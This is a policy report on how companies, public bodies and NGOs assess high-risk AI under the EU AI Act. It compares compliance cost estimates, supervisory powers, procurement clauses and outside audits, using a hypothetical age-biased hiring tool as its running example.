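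Small firms more often need to find out whether the rules apply to them. In the Commission's panel of small and medium-sized companies, 30% named this difficulty, making it the most common, while 18% named access to standards and other compliance tools. In Hacker and colleagues' interviews, small firms asked for concise guidance, a contact point, and money to test products in regulatory sandboxes, where authorities supervise and advise companies during development. The head of Zana Technologies, a digital health company, said a start-up had to hire a regulatory officer as well as a technical director from the start.

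Small firms also have to overcome customers' tendency to assume that big suppliers comply and small ones may not. If the ranking tool's vendor has 20 employees, a credible outside assessment could help it win the city's contract against a famous competitor. A simplified file would save the vendor money, but the vendor might lose the sale if customers didn't trust the file.

Internal auditors need skills before they need another checklist. In ECIIA's survey, 70% of audit departments had fewer than ten full-time posts, and 48% had no IT specialist among their auditors. While 71% claimed a good or fair understanding of how to audit AI, 56% reported a low understanding of the Act. Departments relied mainly on training to close such gaps, and only 14% hired specialists. These figures are two years old, and knowledge of the law has probably improved since, but guidance cannot make up for a lack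 of IT auditors.

Without such a specialist, auditors can confirm that a bias test took place, who approved it and whether anyone acted on the result, but they will struggle to judge whether its sample was large enough. A method meant for them should therefore separate the checks that any trained auditor can do from those that need a statistician. Otherwise, auditors may check only the documents and give the impression that they have audited the whole system.

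### What compliance costs

Estimates range from about €10,000 to €600,000, largely because they count different things.

In October 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) put the cost at €23,850 to €40,400 per system and attributed the figure to the Commission. The article does not name a Commission document or specify whether companies pay once or every year. It limits the figure to systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, and adds that others will cost more. Even if the figure is right, it would not cover a hiring tool whose vendor has no compliance processes in place.

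The Commission's better-documented estimates come from its 2021 impact assessment, which drew on an outside study. DataGuidance's summary of that study puts the average cost at about €30,000 a year for each AI product, or 17% of the investment. These figures imply an investment of roughly €175,000, so the percentage should not be applied to a product that cost €5 million. The think tank CEPS (2021), which worked on the study, explains that the study counted the cost of a quality management system separately, including €71,400 a year for upkeep. Only a company without such a system pays the full amount, and the cost is lower for later products.

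The cost of a quality management system accounts for much of the disagreement. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the cost for a small or mid-sized firm at up to €400,000, including such a system. Commission staff called this misleading because most companies that make AI already have one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Mueller's figure can be right for a firm that has to set up a system and still be too high for one that already has it.

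The *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) from DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's association, gives an even higher estimate. Of its two figures for a small or medium-sized firm, the higher comes from a study by the German AI Association. Robert Kilian co-wrote both that study and the Bertelsmann report, so they are not fully independent sources.

| Estimate | Amount | What it includes |
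|---|---|---|
| European Commission, from its 2021 assessment | About €10,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verifying some systems | Extra costs for companies that already follow standard business procedures |
| 2021 study, as summarised by DataGuidance | About €30,000 a year | Training data, records, information, human oversight, accuracy and robustness |
| Mills | €23,850 to €40,400 | Extra costs for systems already under product-safety and quality rules; Commission document not named |
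| Mueller | Up to €400,000 | Compliance including a quality management system |
| DIGITALEUROPE, lower figure | €319,000, then up to €150,000 a year | Initial costs, which the association attributes to the Commission's assessment |
| DIGITALEUROPE, higher figure | €600,000 | Also compliance staff, management time and more than €200,000 for external certification |

The ranking tool's vendor can skip the certification because it assesses itself. If it already has a quality management system, its costs should be closer to the lower estimates. If it doesn't, and it spends €319,000 before its first sale, it would need to recover €6,380 from each customer if it had 50, or €63,800 from each if it had five. A fixed cost that is minor for a large firm can therefore keep a small one out of the market.

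All of these estimates rest on drafts of the law or on forecasts, because no company has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules. The missing standards add to the uncertainty. The European Commission estimated from its AI Pact survey that compliance without standards would cost 34% more on average, or an extra €68 million to €204 million a year across the EU. The average is 34% only if the 40% of respondents who gave no estimate are counted as expecting no increase. Excluding those respondents raises it to about 57%, and the extra yearly cost to between €113 million and €340 million. The survey's percentages could also come from as few as 15 answers. It is plausible that missing standards raise costs, but the survey is too weak to show precisely by how much.

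### Better methods or fewer duties

Industry organisations usually ask both for help in meeting existing duties, such as clear thresholds or a table of overlapping laws, and for changes that would reduce what companies have to do. In *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), a position paper for European AI companies, EAIF asked for early access to nearly finished standards. It also asked for a delay of at least 12 to 24 months, and for the removal or clarification of the duty to make staff sufficiently knowledgeable about AI.

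EU banks welcomed the delay, Clancy (2026) reported in June in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. But in September, Nagrath (2026) still argued in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, published by a US think tank, that compliance costs and possible fines burden American firms disproportionately, and called for simpler rules.

In March 2026, DIGITALEUROPE asked for regulated products to move from Section A to Section B of Annex I, so that each product's own law would set its AI requirements. Manufacturers would get the single assessment they ask for if that law contains equivalent requirements, but otherwise they would have fewer duties until it is amended. Hacker and colleagues support the same move, but would automatically return a sector to Section A if it had not updated its rules by 2 August 2028. DIGITALEUROPE's statement includes no such condition,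 although an organisation that objects only to duplication would have little reason to reject one.

Hacker and colleagues would also take hiring off the high-risk list and regulate it in a separate directive on AI at work. They acknowledge that their proposals rest on their own judgement as well as on the interviews. A directive written for employment could set better criteria for the ranking tool than a law that also covers border control. But if hiring came off the list before the directive applied, the vendor would have no high-risk duties in the meantime.

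The two kinds of request also differ in how much money they would save companies. Businesses complained about having to register systems that are exempt from the high-risk rules. The European Commission estimates that this takes about two and a half hours and costs €100 per company, or at most €148,500 a year across the EU. Its estimate of the cost of working without standards is more than 400 times as high. If companies mainly want to save money, finished standards are worth far more to them than an end to the registration duty, which Parliament and the Council were right to keep.

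The people interviewed generally preferred refining the Act to reopening it, and some would benefit from stricter enforcement. Empion, which makes recruitment software, complained that companies that take the Act seriously spend money while others ignore it because no authority is checking. Interviewees reported that other firms were deliberately waiting for supervision to begin before complying fully. Better methods would help Empion but would not persuade the waiting companies to comply sooner. The interviewed companies seem to want workable methods first, while the associations also want more time and a narrower law. If the main standards appear in 2027 and the associations then ask for another delay, a lack of methods will no longer be a convincing reason.

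Assessment can also benefit companies. Practitioners interviewed by Lawo and colleagues said that knowing the requirements from the start makes projects easier to plan. Empion regarded documentation as part of good engineering before any law required it. In the interviews by McCormack and colleagues, explanations of how a model worked made senior managers more willing to accept its results. The emotion-recognition team found the age gap in its model only by assessing the model.

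Nobody has measured whether companies that assess early have fewer failures or higher profits, and people who praise the practice may work for better-run firms. The benefit also comes mainly from testing, so it does not justify writing the same result into five documents. But timing clearly matters for the ranking tool. If the vendor finds the age gap during development, it can retrain one model before anyone depends on it. After selling to 50 cities, it would have to correct and retest the tool, inform every customer and perhaps report a breach of discrimination law, and applicants would already have lost their chance of an interview.

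## What public bodies want from assessment methods

While companies mostly ask how much assessment is enough, public bodies have to decide whether to believe the result. What they need to decide this depends on their role.

| Public body | What it decides about the ranking tool | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Whether the vendor complies with the AI Act | Comparable evidence, access to documents and the tool, staff who can test |
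| Agency that uses AI, such as the city | Whether to buy the tool and keep using it | Good contract terms and a way to check the vendor's claims |
| Audit office or rights body | Whether the city uses the tool properly and lawfully | Criteria for judging another part of government, and access to its records |

### What supervisors can demand

The Act gives market surveillance authorities, its national supervisors, strong powers. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, providers of high-risk systems must give them full access to the documentation and the training, validation and test data they need for their work. Authorities can get source code only if they give reasons and need it to judge compliance with Articles 8 to 15. They must also have exhausted the tests and checks they can do with the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

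The EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, also allows unannounced inspections and purchases under a false identity. Article 74 of the AI Act lets authorities use both powers remotely. An inspector could pose as an employer, open an account with a vendor of CV-screening software and submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the graduation year. The vendor would not know about the test, so it could not prepare for it.

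Authorities can use these powers to obtain plenty of evidence, but it may be hard to compare. Suppose three vendors report on age bias. One gives a selection-rate ratio of 0.85, another says its tool's wrongful rejection rate is 3 percentage points higher for older applicants than for younger ones, and a third found no significant difference among 150 applicants per group. All three statements could describe the same tool. An authority with the test data can recalculate the results using one metric, but a common reporting format would save it the work.

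The standards subgroup of the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, asked each national delegation where it needs additional or clearer standards, according to the European Commission. Each delegation consulted authorities, industry and researchers before sending a single answer, so readers cannot tell from the survey what supervisors want as opposed to companies.

A common format matters even more because several authorities may supervise similar systems. Financial supervisors check AI that a bank uses directly in its financial services, such as credit scoring, but another authority checks the same bank's hiring tool. For police systems, member states must choose their data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. The Future of Life Institute reports that Cyprus has put all supervision under one commissioner, while Ireland has given it to 15 existing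 bodies.

### Late appointments and scarce staff

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, European Parliament research service, 2026). Three of the eight were still awaiting final adoption that spring, according to the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page.

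That list made the delay look somewhat worse than it was, because it left out Denmark and Finland, whose laws had been in force since August 2025 and January 2026 respectively. According to the Future of Life Institute's more informative count of 17 June 2026, nine countries had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which designates notified bodies. Another twelve, including Germany and France, had draft laws, announcements or only one of the two authorities, and six had named neither.

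Some countries have made progress since then. Ireland set up a central AI Office at the end of July, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*. But the Commission's list of 7 September still showed several countries without an authority, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, a consultant's commentary (Brinsa, 2026).

A missing contact point also affects cooperation with the EU's AI Office. A national authority that wants the Office to act on a system the Office supervises must send the request through its country's contact point. The Office then has four months to say whether it will act, according to the recitals to the 2026 amendment.

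A government can appoint an authority without giving it staff who can test software. Article 70 of the AI Act requires enough permanent staff with a thorough understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and the relevant standards, but it sets no minimum number. Governments must review these resources every year and report on them to the European Commission every two years. The next report is due in August 2027, four months before the rules on AI used in hiring take effect. Article 70 does not require anyone to publish these reports, so outsiders may not learn which authorities have too few testers.

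The available evidence on staffing is more about the EU level than national authorities. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that limited staff and budgets had hampered enforcement. The AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people.

The Commission calls complaints essential to enforcement, but supervisors cannot count on many from rejected applicants. Even a small team could also estimate how many systems fail by testing a random sample. Suppose an authority has five testers who can each examine 12 systems a year, and 600 high-risk systems are on its market. Examining them all would take ten years. But if the team tested 60 at random in a year and 12 failed, it could estimate that about 10% to 30% of all 600 would fail. A method for supervisors should therefore include a short standard test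 for random samples and a longer one for systems that look suspicious.

The AI Board's agenda in autumn 2026 was mostly about getting the institutions working. According to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026), the Board met on 17 September and discussed the most advanced models and recent incidents, the new transparency rules, cooperation between supervisors, and the governance of conformity assessment. Members also considered lending supervisors' staff to the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees AI in the EU's own institutions. This could spread skills, although a small authority might struggle to spare anyone.

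In November, member states were still exchanging experience on regulatory sandboxes, prohibited practices and appointing supervisors, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The Board also decided to elect its chair for two years, so a chair who starts in 2027 could still be in office when the high-risk rules begin. That should help if the Board turns from institutions to test methods.

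### Access for rights bodies

Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, access documentation kept under the Act. All 27 member states had named their bodies by June 2026. The lists range from one body each in Hungary and Latvia to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain. Hungary named only its data protection authority, which does not mainly deal with discrimination at work.

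Since the 2026 amendment, a rights body has to send its request for documents to the market surveillance authority. The authority must provide them without undue delay, asking the vendor or the city for them if necessary. If the documents do not show whether someone broke the law, the rights body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. The rights body also keeps any power it has under other laws to question a company directly.

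A single channel through the supervisor spares the vendor from answering several bodies, and the supervisor may have technical staff that an equality body lacks. However, the equality body then depends on the supervisor's speed, and "undue delay" sets no fixed deadline. In a country without a supervisor, it has nobody to ask. If the vendor never measured errors for disabled applicants, the equality body will have to ask for a test, and the supervisor will need someone who can run it.

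### What public buyers need from suppliers

The city has no power to inspect a company, so it has to get evidence through the contract. A community of public buyers supported by the European Commission wrote the *EU model contractual clauses for AI* for this purpose. The March 2025 edition builds on terms that Amsterdam developed for its own purchases. It has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others, and public bodies are free to use either.

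In the full version of the clauses, the supplier promises to meet requirements modelled on the Act, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy. It must also correct faults, cooperate with audits and help the buyer explain individual results. The clauses do not cover price, intellectual property or liability, so the buyer has to attach them to an ordinary contract.

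Contract clauses let a customer enforce the vendor's legal duties, which is useful while there are few supervisors. But the parties have to agree on the accuracy levels themselves and record them in an annex. A city gains little if its annex only repeats the Act's word "appropriate" instead of specifying those levels.

Even a precise limit can be hard for one city to check. Suppose the annex allows a gap of at most 2 percentage points between the wrongful rejection rates of older and younger applicants, and requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below that limit. If both rates are about 8%, the city would need roughly 1,400 qualified applicants in each group, even if it measured no gap, but it has only 1,000 qualified older applicants a year. Several cities that bought the system together could combine their data and check the limit within months. They would also have more bargaining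 power.

Buyers could also have all bidders rank the same set of old applications before choosing one, so that they can compare the tools' results instead of relying on brochures. The city would need a legal basis for reusing applicants' data, and recruiters would have to judge the applications again because their original decisions may contain the bias the city wants to avoid.

Smaller public bodies may not know what to ask. Some deployers told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that they wanted templates and checklists, and Spain has produced the most extensive official set so far. Its AI agency, AESIA, published 16 guides in December 2025, drawing on a regulatory sandbox in which providers of twelve high-risk systems worked through the Act's requirements with official support. The first guides introduce the Act, later ones cover its requirements one by one, including risk management,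 data, incidents and technical documentation, and the last explains a set of checklists.

AESIA wrote the guides mainly for providers, but buyers can use them to decide which documents to request. For example, where a guide calls for a vendor to document how representative its data are, the city can ask for that document. The guides are not binding, and they appeared before the 2026 amendment and the first harmonised standard, so buyers should check them against the current law. The evidence on the guides also comes from only a dozen volunteers. Their experience can show which instructions confused people, but not whether systems built with the guides treat applicants more fairly.

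Other countries may produce similar material, since the European Parliament says each member state should have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027. That deadline is late for a city that wants to sign a contract before December. The Commission must pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities when it writes guidelines on the Act.

### How audit offices examine government algorithms

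Supervisors look mainly at products, whereas national audit offices examine how ministries and agencies do their work. The Netherlands Court of Audit was early to include algorithms in such audits. Its 2022 report, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, examined algorithms that agencies were already using and that affected citizens or businesses, ranging from simple decision rules to image analysis.

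The Court of Audit judged them against a framework that it had published in 2021:

- *Governance and accountability*, such as who is responsible for the algorithm and what its purpose is
- *Model and data*, including quality and bias
- *Privacy*, including whether the agency processes personal data lawfully
- *IT controls*, such as who can change the software or see the data

All four parts include ethical questions. Three algorithms met all the basic requirements and six did not. The police, for example, did not check for bias in a system that predicts where and when crime is likely. The national office for identity data had outsourced software that assesses passport photographs and could not itself verify how well the software worked.

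The passport case best shows why procurement matters, because an agency that never secured access from its supplier has nothing to show its auditor. The Court of Audit chose the nine algorithms deliberately, so the result does not mean that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms were inadequate. The result also predates the AI Act, and the agencies may have corrected the faults since.

The framework has an advantage over the Act's own categories because it covers simple rules as well as AI. An auditor can use it on a spreadsheet that gives applicants points for years of experience. Such a spreadsheet probably falls outside the Act, but it could disadvantage people who took time off to care for children. However, the framework does not set a maximum error rate for all algorithms, so the auditor still has to judge whether the agency's own limit is reasonable.

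In 2024 the Court of Audit looked at all of central government instead of selected cases. *Focus on AI in central government* counted 433 AI systems that 70 organisations were using, were testing or had tried. Only about 5% were in the public algorithm register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. The organisations reported these figures themselves, so the true number of systems may be higher. Auditors can examine only the systems they know about, so a complete register is as useful as a better test.

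The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom jointly wrote *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, a guide for public auditors first published in 2020. It lists the risks, the documents to request and the people to interview at each stage of a system, from project management and data through development to use. It also covers tests that auditors can run on the data and the model. An office without a data scientist can do the interviews but not all the tests, so it faces the same shortage of technical staff as the supervisors.

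### What human rights institutions asked of the FRIA template

National human rights institutions are independent public bodies that monitor how the state treats people. In April 2025 their European network, ENNHRI, published ten requests about the official template for fundamental rights impact assessments. By then, at least 15 EU countries had designated their institutions as Article 77 bodies, which could later ask to see completed forms. The table compares the main requests with the situation in December 2026.

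| ENNHRI's request | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Consult the public on the template | Consultation open until 15 January 2027 |
| Publish guidance with it | Draft explanatory notice published |
| Require expertise in fundamental rights | Not in Article 27 |
| Ask whether the agency needs AI at all | Not among the article's six elements |
| Involve the people affected | Suggested in a recital, not required |
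| Treat the assessment as a continuing process | Deployers must update it if they consider an element out of date |

The Commission has largely met the requests about procedure. The remaining requests are harder to meet because they concern what a deployer must know and whom it must ask, and a template cannot easily add duties that the article lacks. A template can still include questions, and ENNHRI suggests the "zero questions" from the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method, about whether AI is the most suitable solution, whether the agency considered alternatives, and what would happen without the system. ENNHRI cites Rotterdam, where an assessment with the Dutch method FRAIA concluded that the city should not use a fraud detection system because of doubts about its transparency and legality.

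The network also warned against leaving the work to data protection officers alone. The 2026 amendment makes this more tempting by letting deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessment. The network wants severity to count for more than likelihood when deployers decide which risks to tackle first, so that a rare but very serious harm is not pushed down the list, as can happen when a matrix multiplies the two scores.

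Finally, ENNHRI asked for the findings to appear in public registers, with narrow exceptions for matters such as trade secrets and national security. People cannot challenge a decision if they do not know how the system contributed to it. Publication would also help other public bodies. If the first city to buy the ranking tool published the age gap it found, the next 49 could ask the vendor about it before signing.

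## What NGOs and affected people want from assessment methods

If neither the vendor nor the city publishes anything, an applicant who suspects age bias has little to go on. A rejection email reveals neither the applicant's rank nor how the tool ranked anyone else. NGOs, researchers and people affected by AI therefore want assessments that outsiders can check or carry out themselves. They make five main demands:

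- *Independent audits*, because a provider that fails its own product loses the sale.
- *Access to data and models* for researchers and journalists, who have uncovered harms that internal checks missed.
- *Publication of results*, so that others can check them and know what to look for in similar systems.
- *A part for affected people*, who may notice problems that no expert thought to test.
- *A route to complaint and remedy*, because applicants gain little from a right they cannot enforce.

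### The comparison with the Digital Services Act

*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) argues in detail for the first two demands. It compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, whose strictest rules apply to very large platforms and search engines.

| | DSA, very large platforms | AI Act, a hiring tool |
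|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | At least once a year | None required |
| Who chooses the auditor | The platform | Does not apply |
| Access for university researchers | Yes, for approved projects on systemic risks | None |
| Access for NGOs and journalists | To non-public data, only if they belong to a research organisation | None |
| After a negative result | The platform has a month to act on the recommendations or justify other measures | The provider decides, unless an authority intervenes |

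Under the DSA, approved researchers must be independent of commercial interests, show that they need the data, and publish their results free of charge. Hartmann and colleagues find that the DSA shuts out most NGOs and journalists, and that the AI Act gives no access even to university researchers.

They give several reasons why internal checks cannot fill this gap. A company can pick the fairness metric that makes its product look best. It can also learn to meet a standard without achieving the standard's purpose. Wirecard, a German payments company, passed several audits before journalists exposed it as a fraud. Standards also take years to write, so they lag behind new kinds of AI.

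Outsiders have different incentives from internal auditors and often know the affected communities better. The US study Gender Shades tested commercial facial recognition products with only the access a customer had, and several of the products later worked better for Black women than before. Hartmann and colleagues would keep internal audits as part of an "audit ecosystem" in which companies, authorities, researchers and NGOs examine different things and share what they find.

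Their examples are good evidence that outsiders can find harms that insiders miss. These are well-known successes, though, so they do not show how often outside audits miss a problem or report one that does not exist. The DSA is also an imperfect model because platforms choose and pay their auditors, and Hartmann and colleagues ask for stricter independence rules. The DSA's provision for researcher access seems more worth copying than its yearly audit.

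### What the law has adopted

| Proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Access to high-risk systems for researchers and civil society | Not in the AI Act |
| NGOs and journalists as approved researchers under the DSA | They still have to belong to a research organisation |
| Funding or tax benefits for voluntary outside audits | Not in the AI Act |
| Publication of audit results, with narrow exceptions | No general duty in the AI Act |
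| Reporting of harm | Providers must report serious incidents to authorities, but not to the public |
| Protection for whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act |
| Legal protection for auditors who act in good faith | Limited protection for evaluators of the most advanced models, under a voluntary code |
| A right to scrape websites for audits | Not in the AI Act |

The rules on incidents and whistleblowers were already in the Act as adopted in 2024, so the law has moved little towards the main proposals since then. Hartmann and colleagues hoped that the Commission would use a delegated act to give NGOs and journalists research access under the DSA. That was optimistic, because a delegated act can hardly remove a condition set by the law it supplements.

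In 2026 the European Parliament and Council let the AI Office appoint outside auditors, but an NGO cannot order such an audit.

### Auditing without permission

Without a right of access, outsiders have four main methods:

- *Test accounts.* An NGO could apply for the city's jobs with paired, invented CVs. It would see who gets an interview, but not the ranks.
- *Donated data.* Volunteers hand over what a system showed or sent them. For hiring, these could be rejection emails and CVs.
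- *Scraping.* Software copies web pages automatically. This works for job advertisements but not for a ranking that only recruiters see.
- *Information requests.* Journalists can ask public bodies for documents, and individuals can ask organisations for the personal data held on them. Uber drivers used such requests to defend their rights as workers, according to Turki's report in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026).

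Companies can stop some of this work. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin NGO, studied Instagram with data that users had donated. Facebook objected that the project broke its terms of service, and the project ended in 2021. Hartmann and colleagues write that Facebook sued, but the headline of the AlgorithmWatch article they cite mentions only threats.

Donated data also have statistical limits. With 150 donors in each age group, a 6-point gap in interview rates would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. People who feel unfairly treated may be more likely to donate, and a larger sample would not correct this bias.

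### An audit of Austria's jobseeker algorithm

Austria's public employment service, AMS, planned to use an algorithm to estimate each jobseeker's chance of finding work. Jobseekers with high, medium and low chances would get different support. Allhutter and colleagues, from the Austrian Academy of Sciences and other institutions, published an audit of the system in 2020, which they had to base on documents.

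AMS's documentation included the formula for one version of the model, a logistic regression. Each characteristic has a weight *w*, which multiplies the odds of finding work (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e^*w*.

| Characteristic | Weight | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 | 13% lower |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 12% lower |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 50% lower |
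| Caring duties, counted only for women | −0.15 | 14% lower |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 49% lower |

Suppose the model gives a man under 30 a 70% chance. With the same record at 55, his chance would be about 54%. The high group began at 66%, so he would drop into the middle group. This might have helped him, because AMS planned to concentrate support there, but a similar drop near that group's lower limit could have left someone else without a training course.

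The weights show that the model predicted worse chances for older people and for women. Those predictions may have been accurate, since employers may have hired fewer people from these groups, but even accurate predictions can carry past discrimination into decisions about support.

The researchers could not reach a firmer conclusion because AMS never released the full prediction model. Without it, they could not run test cases or verify that the documents matched the software. Hartmann and colleagues consider document-only audits weak for this reason. The audit cannot be credited with stopping the system, because the Austrian data protection authority had ordered a halt in August 2020, before the report appeared. A long court dispute followed that order.

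Journalists who examined Rotterdam's welfare fraud system got much further, because they had access to the model's parameters and to what it had learned to predict. They found it was biased against immigrants. Both systems belonged to public bodies, which have to answer freedom of information requests. Private vendors generally don't have to, so the ranking tool would be harder to audit than either system.

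### Participation and remedies

Affected people can help decide what to test. In the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' discussions, for example, parents worried about how reading software would judge children who stutter. A developer who measured only average accuracy would miss that problem. Hartmann and colleagues suggest workshops, interviews and "bias bounties", which reward people for finding biased behaviour. Berendt and colleagues want governments to fund trials of such audits. They also want a central register where authorities, affected people and, if appropriate, the public can read the results.

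Neither paper measures how many more harms participation uncovers. Participation, like the rest of the impact assessment, probably works best before the city signs the contract. The city should pay participants, or only people with free time will come.

People the tool has already harmed need a remedy as well as participation. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone who believes an organisation has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. An explanation might show a 58-year-old applicant why the tool ranked her low, but not whether it ranks others low for the same reason. An NGO that collected many explanations could look for a pattern.

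A complaint does not guarantee an answer, so the non-profit law centre ECNL wants NGOs to press authorities to give complainants feedback. A complaint also does not get the applicant an interview or compensation. She would probably have to sue for those under discrimination law. Berendt and colleagues recommend public money for organisations and ombudspersons who support people in such disputes.

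They also point to Article 77 as a basis for collective lawsuits. This seems mistaken, because that article gives rights bodies access to documents. The AI Act provides for collective actions through a separate directive, but that directive protects consumers, and a job applicant may not count as a consumer.

Berendt and colleagues also cite a US case about Workday's hiring software as an example of a harm that internal checks missed. In 2025 a court allowed applicants to pursue an age discrimination claim together, without finding that the software had discriminated. The case is better evidence of how much a collective claim can help people who could not prove a pattern of discrimination alone.

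### What civil society lacks

Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, looked at what NGOs would need to influence how the Act works in practice. They wrote the report at ECNL for a fund that finances NGOs, which may explain its focus on needs that funding can meet.

They say that resources are scarce and that many NGOs lack the technical skills some of the necessary research requires. They propose a network of technologists whom funders would match with NGOs for well-defined tasks, such as testing one hiring tool. They also want funders to pay for test cases in court, support NGO representatives on official advisory bodies, and offer emergency money outside their normal grant cycles. Hiring a data scientist for one audit would be cheaper than employing one permanently, but someone at the NGO would still have to know which questions to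 ask.

Taking part in standard-setting is difficult even for groups that are admitted to it. According to Berendt and colleagues, European interest groups can request documents, make proposals and comment on drafts, but they cannot vote and can appeal only under very narrow conditions. Many have no experience with technical standards. A vote would therefore be of limited help unless they could also pay someone to follow the drafts for several years.

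### Positions on the 2026 amendment

Digital rights groups think the EU's recent changes to its digital laws, including the delay of the AI Act, go too far, while industry finds the changes too slow (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). The European Parliament says the amendment to the Act helps companies comply and keeps the Act's main provisions. In Verfassungsblog, Raposo criticises the amendment because she thinks the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems.

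For hiring tools, the amendment keeps most of the duties but delays them by 16 months, so the NGOs' objection to the delay is stronger than any claim that the amendment dismantled the Act. In a smaller change, the public EU database will no longer summarise providers' reasons for exempting their systems. Iwańska and colleagues expected NGOs to search the database for wrongly exempted systems. NGOs can still find suspicious systems there, but will struggle to show that an exemption is wrong.

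Many groups are now more concerned about a separate proposal to amend EU data protection law. NGOs, trade unions, consumer groups and others warned in a joint statement of 19 November (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026) that the proposal would considerably weaken fundamental rights. A European Trade Union Institute study, described by Turki, concludes that it would weaken employees' data rights. If workers find it harder to obtain their own data, outsiders could lose one of the few audit methods that don't need the company's permission.

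### Objections to outside access

Companies have reasonable grounds to refuse unlimited access. A trained model may contain trade secrets, and the job applications used to train it contain personal data. Access can also make a system easier to manipulate. If anyone could query the ranking tool, an applicant could submit 500 versions of a CV and keep the one that ranked highest.

Hartmann and colleagues would vary access by group. Many outsiders could send queries, but only approved researchers would see more, under confidentiality agreements and with the data anonymised. For the ranking tool, the vendor could let approved testers submit invented CVs and show them results only for whole groups. The testers could then measure a gap between age groups without learning how to improve an individual CV, but they could not find out what caused the gap.

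Someone also has to pay for access. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that people could use a compulsory interface to get a commercial product for free, though a limit on queries would largely prevent this. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, raises the more serious objection that outside audits shift responsibility from companies to researchers and affected communities, who may lack the resources to carry them out. This is a good reason to keep the provider's own duties, but not to forbid outside audits.

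Outside audits can also be wrong. An NGO that tests a system on 20 metrics may publish the result that looks worst. Hartmann and colleagues reply that other researchers would quickly find the error and that NGOs have a reputation to protect. But others can check the result only if they get the same access, and a correction may attract less attention than the original accusation. Outside auditors are not always independent either. Critics claimed that pymetrics, a US maker of hiring software, had paid the researchers auditing it to narrow the audit's scope.

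Outside auditors should therefore meet the same standards they ask of companies. They should choose their metrics before testing, disclose who paid them, publish their method and let the provider respond before publication. The city can make such audits possible without a new law by requiring the vendor to accept tests by approved researchers and let them publish the results.
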